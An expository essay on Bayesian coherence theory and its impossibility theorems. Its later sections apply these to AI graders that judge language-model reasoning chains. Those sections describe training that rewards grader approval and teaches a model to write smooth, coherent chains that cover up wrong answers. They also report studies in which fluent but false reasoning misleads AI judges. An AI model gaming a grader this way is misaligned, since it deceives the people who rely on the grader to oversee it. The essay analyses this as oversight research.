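Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first impossibility theorem in a 2003 book. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) gives a compact version that needs only Bayes' theorem and a pair of examples.

Suppose three independent witnesses each make a different claim. Each witness makes their claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false. Let x = q/p, the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 has x = 0.1. Let a0, a1, a2 and a3 be the probabilities, before any reports, that exactly zero, one, two and three of the claims are false.

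1. If all three claims are true, the probability of getting all three reports is p × p × p = p³. Independence is what allows us to multiply.
2. Each false claim replaces one p with q, which equals px. If exactly i claims are false, the probability of the three reports is therefore p³xⁱ.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that all the claims are true given the reports is a0p³ / (a0p³ + a1p³x + a2p³x² + a3p³x³).
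4. Cancelling p³ gives

P(all true | reports) = a0 / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + a3x³)

Now take two sets of three claims, S and T, with these probabilities before the reports:

| | All true (a0) | One false (a1) | Two false (a2) | All false (a3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Both sets start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true. Once the reports are in, the likelier set depends on how good the witnesses are:

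| Likelihood ratio of each report | x | Probability that S is all true | Probability that T is all true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.649 |

The difference between the two denominators is 0.1x − 0.6x² + 0.5x³, which factorises as 0.1x(1 − x)(1 − 5x). Between 0 and 1 it is zero only at x = 0.2, so the sets swap places there.

The swap happens because two mistakes matter much more when witnesses are unreliable. With good witnesses, x² and x³ are tiny, so almost all the remaining doubt is whether exactly one witness is wrong. The probability of exactly one false claim was higher for S (0.30) than for T (0.20). With poor witnesses, two mistakes are also a real possibility, which counts heavily against T, where the probability of exactly two false claims was 0.70.

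A coherence measure in this debate depends only on the probabilities of the claims, so it ranks S and T the same way however good the witnesses are. But S is more likely to be true when the witnesses' likelihood ratio is 2, and T is more likely when it is 10. Whichever set a measure ranks higher, it is therefore wrong in one of the two cases. Overlap, for example, is 0.11 for S and 0.05 for T, so it ranks S higher, which is wrong when the ratio is 10.

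The problem does not arise for pairs of claims. If two pairs have the same a0, they can differ only in how the remaining probability divides between "one false" and "both false". Moving some of it from "one false" to "both false" makes the pair more probable at every level of reliability. With three claims, the remaining probability divides three ways, so one set can do better on single errors and worse on double ones. For sets of more than three, Bovens and Hartmann give a general recipe. They take three neighbouring terms of the series, such as a1, a2 and a3, and remove some probability from the middle one, giving a third of the amount removed to the term before and two thirds to the term after. Which set is more probable, the old or the new, then switches at a likelihood ratio of exactly 2.

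Bovens and Hartmann present the result as a clash between four attractive assumptions: that coherence depends on the probabilities of the claims, that it applies to sets of any size, that greater coherence makes a set more probable when other things are equal, and that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. They think the last assumption is the weakest. In their view, some pairs of sets can't be ranked, and in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003) they develop a partial ranking that leaves such pairs out. They compare the result to Kenneth Arrow's theorem in economics, which shows that no way of combining people's preferences into a social ranking can meet a few modest conditions.

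### Olsson's theorem

Olsson proved a different theorem, about two witnesses who say exactly the same thing, the kind of case Lewis started from. Each witness is either fully reliable, with probability r, or guessing, and we don't know which. The claim has a prior probability of h, and a guesser makes it with probability h whether or not it is true, as someone picking a suspect at random would.

A witness asserts a true claim with probability r + (1 − r)h, because reliable witnesses always assert it and guessers sometimes do. Only guessers assert a false claim, which gives a probability of (1 − r)h. Putting these into Bayes' theorem and simplifying gives

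P(claim | both reports) = [h + r(1 − h)]² / [h + r²(1 − h)]

This probability is lowest at h = r/(1 + r) and rises in both directions from there. One might instead expect it to rise steadily with h, since a claim that was likelier to begin with should be likelier afterwards. It rises as h gets small for the reason Lewis gave, that two guessers would hardly ever hit on the same unlikely claim. The theorem relies on the fact that the position of the low point depends on r.

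Suppose two witnesses name the same suspect, either from a line-up of ten or from a line-up of four, with all the suspects equally likely to be guilty:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Probability of guilt, ten suspects | Probability of guilt, four suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Shogenji's ratio is 10 for the larger line-up and 4 for the smaller, so it ranks agreement on one suspect out of ten as more coherent. That ranking matches only the top row, while a measure with the opposite ranking would match only the bottom row. The same argument works for any two prior probabilities below one half, because we can always choose r so that the low point lies below both or above both. A further step in the proof covers higher probabilities.

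A measure can therefore be truth-conducive in this situation only if it gives every pair of identical reports the same score, whatever the reports say. The overlap measure does this, because identical statements always score 1. Olsson's theorem therefore doesn't rule it out, but for the same reason it can't help us decide which pair of identical reports to believe. The Bovens–Hartmann theorem still applies to it, as S and T show.

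Neither theorem implies the other. Bovens and Hartmann's proof compares sets of different claims from witnesses whose reliability is known, and it keeps the prior probability of the whole set fixed. Olsson's proof compares cases of complete agreement and lets that prior probability vary. It also treats the witnesses' reliability as uncertain, so their agreement can make us think them more reliable. Bovens and Hartmann argue in their book that their result extends to witnesses of uncertain reliability.

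### Can a measure escape by calling it a tie?

S and T rule out only measures that rank one above the other. Olsson noticed that a measure could give them equal scores. Bovens and Hartmann's definition of truth-conduciveness excludes this, since it requires equally coherent sets to be equally probable. But Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, see no reason for a coherentist to accept that requirement. The original idea was only that *more* coherence means a higher probability, which doesn't cover ties.

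In a similar reply to Olsson, Meijs and Douven argue that people have no clear intuition about whether two witnesses who both say "Smith" are more coherent than two who both say "Jones or Smith", so a measure loses little by treating all complete agreement alike. Olsson answers that courts often hear witnesses who say the same thing, and that how far we should believe them varies enormously with what they say and how many of them there are. A measure that always gives a tie in such cases is no help to a court, even though Meijs and Douven are right that ties are logically possible.

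Ties cause more problems for sets of three claims. Another set, U, has probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.60. This is S with 0.05 moved from "one false" to "all false", which makes U likelier than S to be entirely true at every level of reliability. But U and T also swap places, at a likelihood ratio of 11. A measure that ties every pair of sets that swap places must give both S and U the same score as T, so it scores S and U equally even though U is always likelier to be entirely true. Similar chains of ties link almost any two sets of three claims with the same prior probability of being entirely true, so a numerical measure that relies on ties to avoid the theorem could hardly ever distinguish such sets.

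Bovens and Hartmann's partial ranking does better here because it can rank U above S without ranking T against either. But it often leaves pairs unranked. Olsson adds that even a perfect comparative ranking would be less than Lewis wanted. Lewis thought we can't know exactly how reliable our memories are, so he needed high coherence to mean a high probability of truth for any reliability above zero.

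### What should stay the same?

Meijs and Douven also describe two sets of claims that would be hard to regard as equally coherent. One set contains three unrelated claims: this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, and today is Thursday. The other contains three related ones: this bird is black, it is a crow, and it has a lifelong mate. Meijs and Douven assign probabilities so that both sets have the same prior chance of being entirely true. The claims about the bird support one another and overlap more, so by any reasonable standard they are more coherent. Yet at some levels of reliability, the unrelated claims are more likely to all be true.

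Meijs and Douven blame this result on what Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed, which is the probability that all the claims in a set are true together. They suggest fixing the probability of each individual claim instead, so that coherence can show up as a higher probability that the claims are all true together. If three claims each have a one in five chance of being true, it seems reasonable to say that they fit together better the more often they are all true at once. In 2006 Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample to truth-conduciveness under this rule, but they hadn't proved that none existed.

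The formula for three reports can provide one. The table shows, for two sets of claims, how often each combination of true and false claims would occur in 1,000 similar cases. False claims are spread evenly over the three positions.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Probability all true, likelihood ratio 2 | Probability all true, likelihood ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
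| V | 24 | 108 | 312 | 556 | 0.106 | 0.793 |
| W | 28 | 216 | 84 | 672 | 0.116 | 0.716 |

Each claim in either set is true in 200 of the 1,000 cases. The claims in W are true together more often, so W is more coherent on Meijs and Douven's suggestion, as it is when measured by overlap or Shogenji's ratio. But when the witnesses are good, V is more likely to be entirely true. Meijs and Douven allowed that one could answer this sort of example by denying that W is clearly more coherent. That reply has some merit. Any one claim supports another more strongly in W than in V, but the third claim is more likely given the other two in V (0.4, compared with 0.28 in W). Even so, the example defeats the simple rule that, for claims of equal individual probability, a set is more coherent the more often all its claims are true.

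Olsson rejects both rules because he thinks we should fix only things that can vary independently of coherence. Shogenji's ratio depends heavily on prior probabilities, so fixing them also restricts how coherent a set can be. Meijs and Douven reply that the restriction is slight. If the prior probability of the whole set is 0.05, Shogenji's ratio can still take any value from 0.05 upwards. That does seem to leave plenty of room for a fair comparison. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the strategy can defeat itself. The more we hold fixed, the more easily a measure qualifies as truth-conducive, until coherence is truth-conducive merely by definition.

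### Does coherence depend only on what the reports say?

Both theorems assume that coherence depends on the contents of reports, not on who made them or how reliable they are. Huemer questioned this assumption in the 2011 paper on coherentism, and Schubert and Olsson found a type of case in which it does look wrong in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs* (2012).

Two witnesses say that Jones committed a crime. A third says that the first witness is reliable, and a fourth says that the second is. Suppose instead that the third witness says it will be windy tomorrow, and the fourth says the American economy will fall into a depression. The second set of reports is obviously less coherent than the first. But judged by content alone, the two sets are equally coherent, because the first witness's reliability has no bearing on whether Jones is guilty until we know that the first witness accused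 Jones.

Schubert and Olsson therefore propose that two reports support each other if each makes the other's claim more probable, given that the other report has already been made. This gives the right result in their examples. It also means that the impossibility theorems no longer cover sets that include claims about reliability.

This escape creates a problem for coherentists. To work out how coherent their beliefs are on this definition, people must already know how reliable they are, meaning how strongly the fact that they believe something indicates that it is true. Coherentists wanted to infer that reliability from the coherence of their beliefs, so they can't use it as a premise. The escape also risks making the claim trivial, as holding too much fixed did. If a measure may depend on the witnesses' reliability, we could define coherence as the probability that the claims are true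 given the reports. More coherence would then always mean a higher probability, but we would have to work out the probability first.

Lydia McGrew, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, considers whether pieces of evidence together support a further hypothesis, rather than looking only at the contents of the reports. Evidence is coherent *for* a hypothesis if the pieces jointly raise its probability and each contributes to the increase. Coherence in this sense does count in the hypothesis's favour, but whether the pieces jointly raise its probability depends on how they came about, which can't be determined from their contents alone.

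### Links between coherence and truth that remain

The theorems show that a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true. They are compatible with several weaker connections between coherence and truth. The simplest is that serious incoherence is often a good reason to recheck the claims.

In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, Roche argues that if we know only that a person holds a certain belief, learning that their whole belief system is coherent makes that belief more probable. If the belief is true, it is more likely that all the person's beliefs are true, and beliefs that are all true must be consistent, which coherence requires. So the truth of the belief makes coherence more probable, and whenever one thing makes another more probable, the reverse is also true. But support doesn't always pass along a chain like this. Learning that a card is a heart makes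 it more likely to be red, and learning that a card is red makes it more likely to be a diamond, but a heart is never a diamond. Roche therefore adds a condition under which support does pass along. The conclusion is that coherence raises the probability of truth by some amount, which could be tiny. It doesn't follow that more coherence raises it more.

Coherence may also be better evidence that sources are reliable than that their claims are true. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed in 2007 that, in a standard type of case, a higher score on some coherence measures means the sources are more likely to be reliable. But in 2012 Schubert proved that no measure has this property in general.

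Another approach is to ask how often a measure works instead of whether it always does. *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere 2008) defines degrees of truth-conduciveness to capture this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angere's computer simulations show that for nearly all the established measures, the more coherent set is also the more probable one in most cases. But Angere also found that when we know very little, all the measures do about equally well, and so does the prior probability of the claims. A coherence formula then seems to add little to asking how plausible the claims were to begin with. The differences between the measures grow as we learn more.

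Hartmann and Trpin tested whether coherence can separate sets of claims that are entirely true from sets that contain a falsehood, which is closer to what a judge of reports needs to know. Each set contains two to seven claims. Their program creates between 5 and 100 possible worlds and gives them random probabilities. It picks at random which worlds make each claim true and which world is the actual one. It then gives each claim a piece of evidence that is true in the actual world and makes the claim more probable. The program compares only sets with the same prior probability of being entirely true, so a coherence measure can't do well just by following that probability.

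Each measure's score was its "area under the curve", the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true set a higher coherence score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages ran from roughly 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the measure and the number of worlds. All the measures did better than guessing, but even at 0.72 a false set scores higher than a true one more than a quarter of the time.

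One of the two best measures for the larger sets was introduced in the paper itself. It divides the overlap between the claims by the overlap they would have if they were unrelated. The paper illustrates it with two versions of a case about party guests. In the first, Mr A and Ms B are both keen on parties, but she tends to avoid him. In the second, they rarely go out, but she is much more likely to come if he does. The claims that he came and that she came fit together better in the second version, but plain overlap is higher in the first (0.55 against 0.26) because both guests go to parties so often. The new measure gives 0.93 for the first version and 4.2 for the second, where anything above 1 counts as coherent. The other leading measure did about equally well, but it requires 966 separate calculations for a set of seven claims.

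Hartmann and Trpin required each claim in their simulations to be supported by true evidence because, as they say, fairy tales are highly coherent without being true. A claim can still be false, but something true always counts in its favour. The simulations therefore suggest that coherence is a useful but fallible guide for claims that already have some connection to the facts. They don't show that it would work for claims without one.

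Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, later simulated investigators who treat a drop in coherence as a sign that something has gone wrong. This made their beliefs more accurate when the evidence contained random errors, but tended to mislead them when it was systematically biased. If most of the evidence is wrong in the same direction, the accurate reports are the ones that don't fit. Similarly, in the parcel claim, repeated attempts would correct an occasional misreading but not an error caused by a smudged postmark.

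## Why a coherent chain from one author is weak evidence

In Hartmann and Trpin's simulations, coherence was a useful guide because something true counted in favour of every claim. The steps of a reasoning chain carry no such guarantee. One model writes them all, and it writes them to lead up to an answer. The case for treating the coherence of such a chain as weak evidence rests on four premises:

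1. The grader sees only the text of the chain.
2. One author chose the steps to fit together, so they are not independent reports.
3. An author can often give a wrong answer a chain that is as coherent as the chain for the right answer.
4. Training makes whatever passes the grader more common, whether or not the answer is right.

If all four premises hold, wrong answers come with coherent chains almost as often as right answers do, so the likelihood ratio of a coherent chain is close to 1. Some premises fail for some tasks, so it matters how each one works.

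### Five steps, one report

Lewis's novelist can make a story as coherent as anyone likes, because one person controls every sentence. To find out how much evidence such a text still carries, we can take it a step at a time. For a claim H and steps s1 to sn, the likelihood ratio of the whole chain is a product:

P(s1, …, sn | H) / P(s1, …, sn | not-H) = r1 × r2 × … × rn

Here ri is how many times more probable step i is if H is true than if H is false, given the steps before it. The formula holds for any text, whether or not its steps are independent.

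Suppose again that the parcel was equally likely to arrive on any day from 10 to 19 March. The model reads postmarks correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine days. When it writes that the parcel arrived on 13 March, the likelihood ratio for that date is 0.9 / (0.1/9) = 81. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, or a probability of 90%. The model then writes that delivery took 10 days. Any model that can subtract will write this after "13 March", whatever the postmark shows, so this step has a ratio of 1. Comparing 10 days with the 12-day limit also has a ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 90%. A grader that counted "10 days" as another independent report of the date would multiply by 81 again and get 99.9%.

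The chain therefore provides about as much evidence as the one reading it contains. Its coherence shows only that the model made no visible slip after that reading, such as writing "14 days" after "13 March".

A chain could contain several real reports. If the model had checked both the postmark and the courier's log, each could have a ratio above 1. But a grader that sees only the text can't tell whether the model consulted the log or just wrote a line that would fit. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, defines an "observability gap" that puts a number on this problem:

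gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes, and I(O; C) is how much of that uncertainty the observable signals remove. The gap is 0 if the signals fully determine the causes and 1 if they carry no information about them. For a date written by the model that reads postmarks with 90% accuracy, the gap is about 0.24. For a date written to justify a refusal, whatever the postmark shows, the gap is 1, though the grader may see the same sentence in both cases.

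### How a wrong answer gets a coherent chain

It is easy to write a coherent chain to a wrong answer. The writer starts with a good chain for the right answer, changes one premise that the answer depends on and the reader can't check, and reworks the later steps to match. In the parcel chain, changing 17 March to 13 March is enough. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gives a real example of a chain that starts from an incorrect premise and builds a plausible, locally consistent story on it.

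The result is the kind of rival system the alternative systems objection describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* shows how easy it is to produce one. The statement "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces". The article uses this example against the theory that coherence *makes* a statement true, but the same problem arises when coherence is used as evidence of truth.

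Some coherentists accept that two people with incompatible but equally coherent beliefs can both be justified. They may be right about justification, but a grader deciding whether to pay the refund has to choose between the two accounts.

The isolation objection is that a pure coherence theory gives experience no essential part in choosing beliefs, which is why rival systems are so easy to build. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour gives it to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, such as the one about the red book, which the believer doesn't choose. On his view, a justified system must include the belief that a reasonable variety of these are likely to be true. Because people can't pick their spontaneous beliefs to suit the rest of the system, this requirement limits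 how many rival systems they could hold.

This reply works fairly well for a person looking at a red book. It helps a grader much less, because an author can choose every line of a chain. The author may have written "The parcel arrived on 13 March" after something like a spontaneous reading of the postmark, but the grader has only the sentence. Keith Lehrer, another coherentist, relies instead on people's beliefs about when they are reliable. A grader would then need to know how reliable the author is, which the chain can't establish. BonJour had abandoned coherentism by 1999.

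Chacón Sartori's experiments show that a coherent explanation can be wrong even when its author has no reason to deceive. In one experiment, models tuned a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, without being able to see much of what determines the result. The models' actions succeeded at a rate 31 percentage points higher than the rate at which their explanations named the real mechanism, but the explanations were still coherent. The study covers only two domains, so the gap may differ in size in others.

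### How the likelihood ratio falls

As an invented example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 600 are right. Its chains are coherent for 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The grader sees 570 coherent chains with right answers and 160 with wrong ones, so an answer with a coherent chain is 78% likely to be right (570 of 730). The table shows how this percentage changes as coherent chains become more common among the wrong answers.

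| Wrong answers with coherent chains | Likelihood ratio of a coherent chain | Right, if the chain is coherent | Right, if the chain is incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 | 78% | 11% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 67% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 61% | 43% |
| 95% | 1 | 60% | 60% |

If 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers have coherent chains, a coherent chain raises the probability of a right answer from 60% to about 61%, while an incoherent chain lowers it to 43%. The effects differ in size because nearly all chains are coherent, whether the answer is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio of right to wrong answers must therefore be close to 1 for a coherent chain (0.95 / 0.90), but it can be well below 1 for an incoherent one (0.05 / 0.10).

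Checking for incoherence is therefore still worthwhile, but it finds fewer wrong answers when more of them have coherent chains. In the top row, 240 of the 400 wrong answers have incoherent chains. That number falls to 40 when 90% of the wrong answers have coherent chains.

Training can cause this change in different ways, some of them harmless. Suppose the grader's verdict is the reward, and training makes 200 of the 240 incoherent wrong answers coherent. The model may have learnt to avoid the slips, so that those 200 answers are now right, or it may have learnt to write smoother chains for the same wrong answers.

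| | Right and coherent | Right and incoherent | Wrong and coherent | Wrong and incoherent | Share of coherent chains with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 570 | 30 | 160 | 240 | 78% |
| The model corrects 200 slips | 770 | 30 | 160 | 40 | 83% |
| The model covers up 200 slips | 570 | 30 | 360 | 40 | 61% |

The grader passes 930 chains in both of the lower rows. The pass rate alone would therefore show the same rise, from 73% to 93%, whether the model had become more accurate or its mistakes had become harder to detect.

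Training might also just make the model repeat its coherent outputs and drop its incoherent ones. The share of right answers would then rise from 60% to 78% and stop there, because every remaining chain would be coherent and the grader would have no basis for choosing among them.

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni (2025) found signs of both correction and covering up in mathematics. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, using formal logic to look for errors in the steps. Training made the chains more coherent overall. The biggest gains came on problems that the model had failed before training and solved afterwards, which looks like correction. But chains also became more coherent without becoming valid or reaching the right answer. Since this happened even though the reward was based on the answer, rewarding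 coherence itself would presumably make the effect stronger.

### Long chains

A longer chain has more places to go wrong. If a chain has ten steps and each is 95% probable given the earlier ones, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This is a fair estimate of whether the whole chain is correct, but it can understate the probability of the conclusion, which may be true even if a step is false. The rule of total probability counts both possibilities:

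P(conclusion) = P(conclusion | all steps true) × P(all steps true) + P(conclusion | some step false) × P(some step false)

Suppose true steps guarantee a true conclusion, and a chain with a false step still reaches the right answer a quarter of the time, as a guess among four options would. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70 of being true. The refusal in the parcel case can also be right even if the date was misread. The reading of 13 March is 90% likely to be correct, but no refund is due if the parcel came on any day up to 15 March, which includes five of the other nine days. The refusal is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 5/9, or about 96%, likely to be right.

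The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in 2000 that historical arguments for Christian doctrine suffer from "dwindling probabilities". Such an argument depends on a series of claims, such as that God exists, that God would reveal important truths, and that Jesus rose from the dead. Plantinga gave each claim a probability he considered generous, around 0.8 or 0.9, assuming the earlier claims were true. After six multiplications, the result was 0.35.

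Plantinga's target was a book by Richard Swinburne. Swinburne points out in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, which comes from a 2004 paper, that 0.35 is the probability of the whole series of claims, and that the doctrine could be true even if some of the intermediate claims were false. Plantinga had acknowledged this by calling the product a minimum, but did not develop the point. Swinburne adds that long arguments aren't always weak. If 90 widgets sampled from a batch of 100 are all red, it is reasonable to be 90% sure that the other ten are all red too. That 90% is also a product of ten probabilities, but they average almost 0.99.

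C. I. Lewis made a similar mistake in 1929, when he argued that if every probability depended on another probability, multiplying them all would give zero, so something must be certain. Bertrand Russell independently made the same argument in 1948, and admitted the error within weeks when Hans Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) tell this story and work out the result when the calculation includes the missing possibilities.

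Let α be the probability that a claim is true if the claim supporting it is true, and β the probability that it is true if the supporting claim is false. In the simplest case these are the same at every link. The rule of total probability gives, for each link,

P(claim) = β + (α − β) × P(supporting claim)

Write γ for α − β. Substituting this formula into itself for each of m intermediate claims gives

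P(conclusion) = β(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵐ) + γᵐ⁺¹ × P(starting point)

If γ is less than 1, its powers shrink towards zero as the chain gets longer. The starting point then has less and less influence, and the probability of the conclusion approaches β / (1 − γ).

Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate this with a line of bacteria. A bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother has it and 0.04 if she doesn't. The table lists their figures for the latest descendant and adds, in the last column, the probability that every bacterium in the line has the trait, assuming that each one's chances depend only on its mother.

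| Intermediate generations | Descendant has the trait (ancestor 0.70) | Descendant has the trait (ancestor 0.95) | Whole line has the trait (ancestor 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| 10 | 0.743 | 0.885 | 0.851 |
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.569 |
| 100 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.344 |

Plantinga's calculation corresponds to the last column, which falls towards zero. The probability for the descendant settles at 0.8 whatever its starting value. Both results are correct, so it must be clear which probability a grader is estimating. A longer chain should score much lower if the grader is judging whether every step is right, but length may matter much less if it is judging the answer.

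Foundations don't fade in the parcel chain. Given the posting date, "arrived on 13 March" and "took 10 days" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so α is 1 and β is 0, and misreading the arrival date makes the duration wrong too. In a long chain of merely probable inferences, by contrast, even a certain starting point has little influence on the conclusion. The conclusion's probability depends mainly on how often inferences of that kind hold, and the text doesn't give those frequencies either.

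Rewarding consistency is also awkward with long texts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a historian who has carefully checked every claim in her book and has good reason to believe each one. She also knows that historians make mistakes, so she believes that at least one of the claims is false. Her beliefs are inconsistent, yet some philosophers think she is justified in holding all of them. A grader that penalised every contradiction would give the book a better score if she left out her admission that it contains an error.

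### Why detail persuades

Adding a claim to a story can't make the whole story more probable on the same evidence, but it often makes the story more convincing. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and it is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 20 of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and 15 of those are feminists, the probabilities are 0.02 for the shorter description and 0.015 for the longer one. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and "feminist" improves the resemblance.

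Rick's claim that Tweety is a penguin also added a detail, but his independent report brought new evidence that more than made up for the lower joint probability. Swinburne makes the same point about long arguments, whose overall probability can rise if each new claim comes with new evidence. An author who adds a detail without checking anything adds a claim but no new evidence for it.

Chacón Sartori uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple, elegant and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Chacón Sartori suggests that language models tend to give lovely explanations because training favours text that people find compelling. An explanation of the parcel's date that mentions a closed bridge and a driver's new route may be lovelier than the bare date, but each added detail is another thing that could be false.

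Each reason an author adds lowers the probability that everything they wrote is true, but not the probability that their answer is. Reasons can make an answer more credible, but models also respond to the amount of reasoning. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested what happens when a user disputes a model's answer. The models gave way most often to a full argument, less often to a shortened one and least often to a bare answer, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Better arguments were still more persuasive, and the models were less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one.

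### Where a grader can do better

A grader usually has some information beyond the text. If that includes the year Einstein died, the grader can reject a chain that gets the year wrong. This is an exception to the premise that the grader has only the text, and it may be a large one for questions about well-known facts. The grader still can't check a claim about a postmark if its only information about that postmark comes from the text.

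Graders also don't always use the information they have. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI graders an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. Without an explanation, the graders accepted on average 77% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With a reasoning chain, the graders accepted 88% and 71%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from 1.33 to 1.24, even though the graders had the image in both cases. Persuasive explanations also misled graders on easy questions they could answer correctly on their own.

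Asking for specifics is worthwhile because false details tend to conflict with known facts. A liar who invents a closed bridge risks meeting someone who crossed it that day. Suppose a grader has a 20% chance of catching each false detail. A chain with five separate false details then gets past it only 33% of the time, compared with 80% for a chain with one. But the parcel chain needs only one false reading, from which its other mistakes follow. If the grader's verdict is the reward, training will also favour chains whose falsehoods the grader can't check.

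The strongest objection is that a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. If a mathematics problem states everything needed to solve it, and the grader can verify every inference, then no wrong answer can have a chain that passes. Even passing an imperfect check is strong evidence. If a grader passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises a probability of 60% to 97%. But the grader must test whether the whole argument is valid. Samineni's results show that individual steps can look better while the whole solution remains invalid.

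Outside mathematics, the doubtful part of an argument is often its premises. The probability that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the sum of the probabilities that each is false. The conclusion of a valid argument from three premises that are each 95% probable is therefore at least 85% probable. With ten such premises, that minimum falls to 50%. The 95% has to be justified by something outside the argument, because an argument's validity doesn't show whether its premises are true.

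## How AI graders respond to fluent but wrong reasoning

A coherent reasoning chain should make a grader only slightly more confident in an answer. To measure how much chains sway graders, Minzhu Tu and colleagues had ten models grade the same answers with and without the chain in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. The answers came from three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, and from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. The study used 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (facts that the answerer has to combine), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

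The graders had no reference answers and couldn't write out any reasoning before giving a verdict. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so some rejections may only have been doubts.

### Marking with and without the chain

The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, got only 23.2% of the Natural Questions right. When Qwen3-8B graded its own answers, it passed 57.8% of them without the chains and 88.0% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate on the same answers fell from 43.0% without the chains to 18.8% with them. The paper gives each grader's mistakes as shares of all the answers. Dividing those by the share of answers that were wrong (76.8%) or right (23.2%) gives the rates below, first without the chain and then with it.

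| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 3.9 → 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 2.9 → 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 2.0 → 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 3.2 → 7.4 |

Seeing the chains of reasoning made a pass from Qwen3-8B almost worthless as evidence that an answer was right. It made a pass from Claude much stronger evidence, although Claude then rejected 44% of the right answers. GLM4-Z1-32B had the highest likelihood ratio of the ten graders when it saw only the answers, but lost most of that advantage once it saw the chains. So a grader that is good at marking bare answers can still be misled by an argument.

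One of the questions asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B's chain first places the song on *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then suggests that the girl was a fan who took part in the video shoot, names her as Amanda Kessel, and adds that she may have been the girlfriend of a friend of the band. The right answer is Lisa Stelly. The rest of the chain is consistent with the opening mistake, and Tu and colleagues use the case to show how such a story misleads weaker graders. Knowledge of the band's albums could have given a grader reason to doubt the chain from the first line.

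In mathematics, a grader's overall accuracy can hide the problem when most of the answers it grades are right. On GSM8K, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Seeing the chains raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a grader from 75% to 95% because it began to pass nearly everything, including 26 of the 30 wrong answers, compared with 12 before. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, it passed 37 of the wrong ones without the chains and 59 with them. The number of wrong answers passed also rose for GPT-4o, from one to six, but fell for Claude, from 49 to 38.

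### Chains from a stronger author

The chains that Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 graded came from a small model, so their results don't show that a capable grader can safely read the chain. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and chains for Natural Questions, it got 46.4% right, and its chains misled every grader the study tested on them.

| Grader | Wrong answers passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
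|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 3.3 → 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 5.5 → 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% → 94% | 4.4 → 1.0 |
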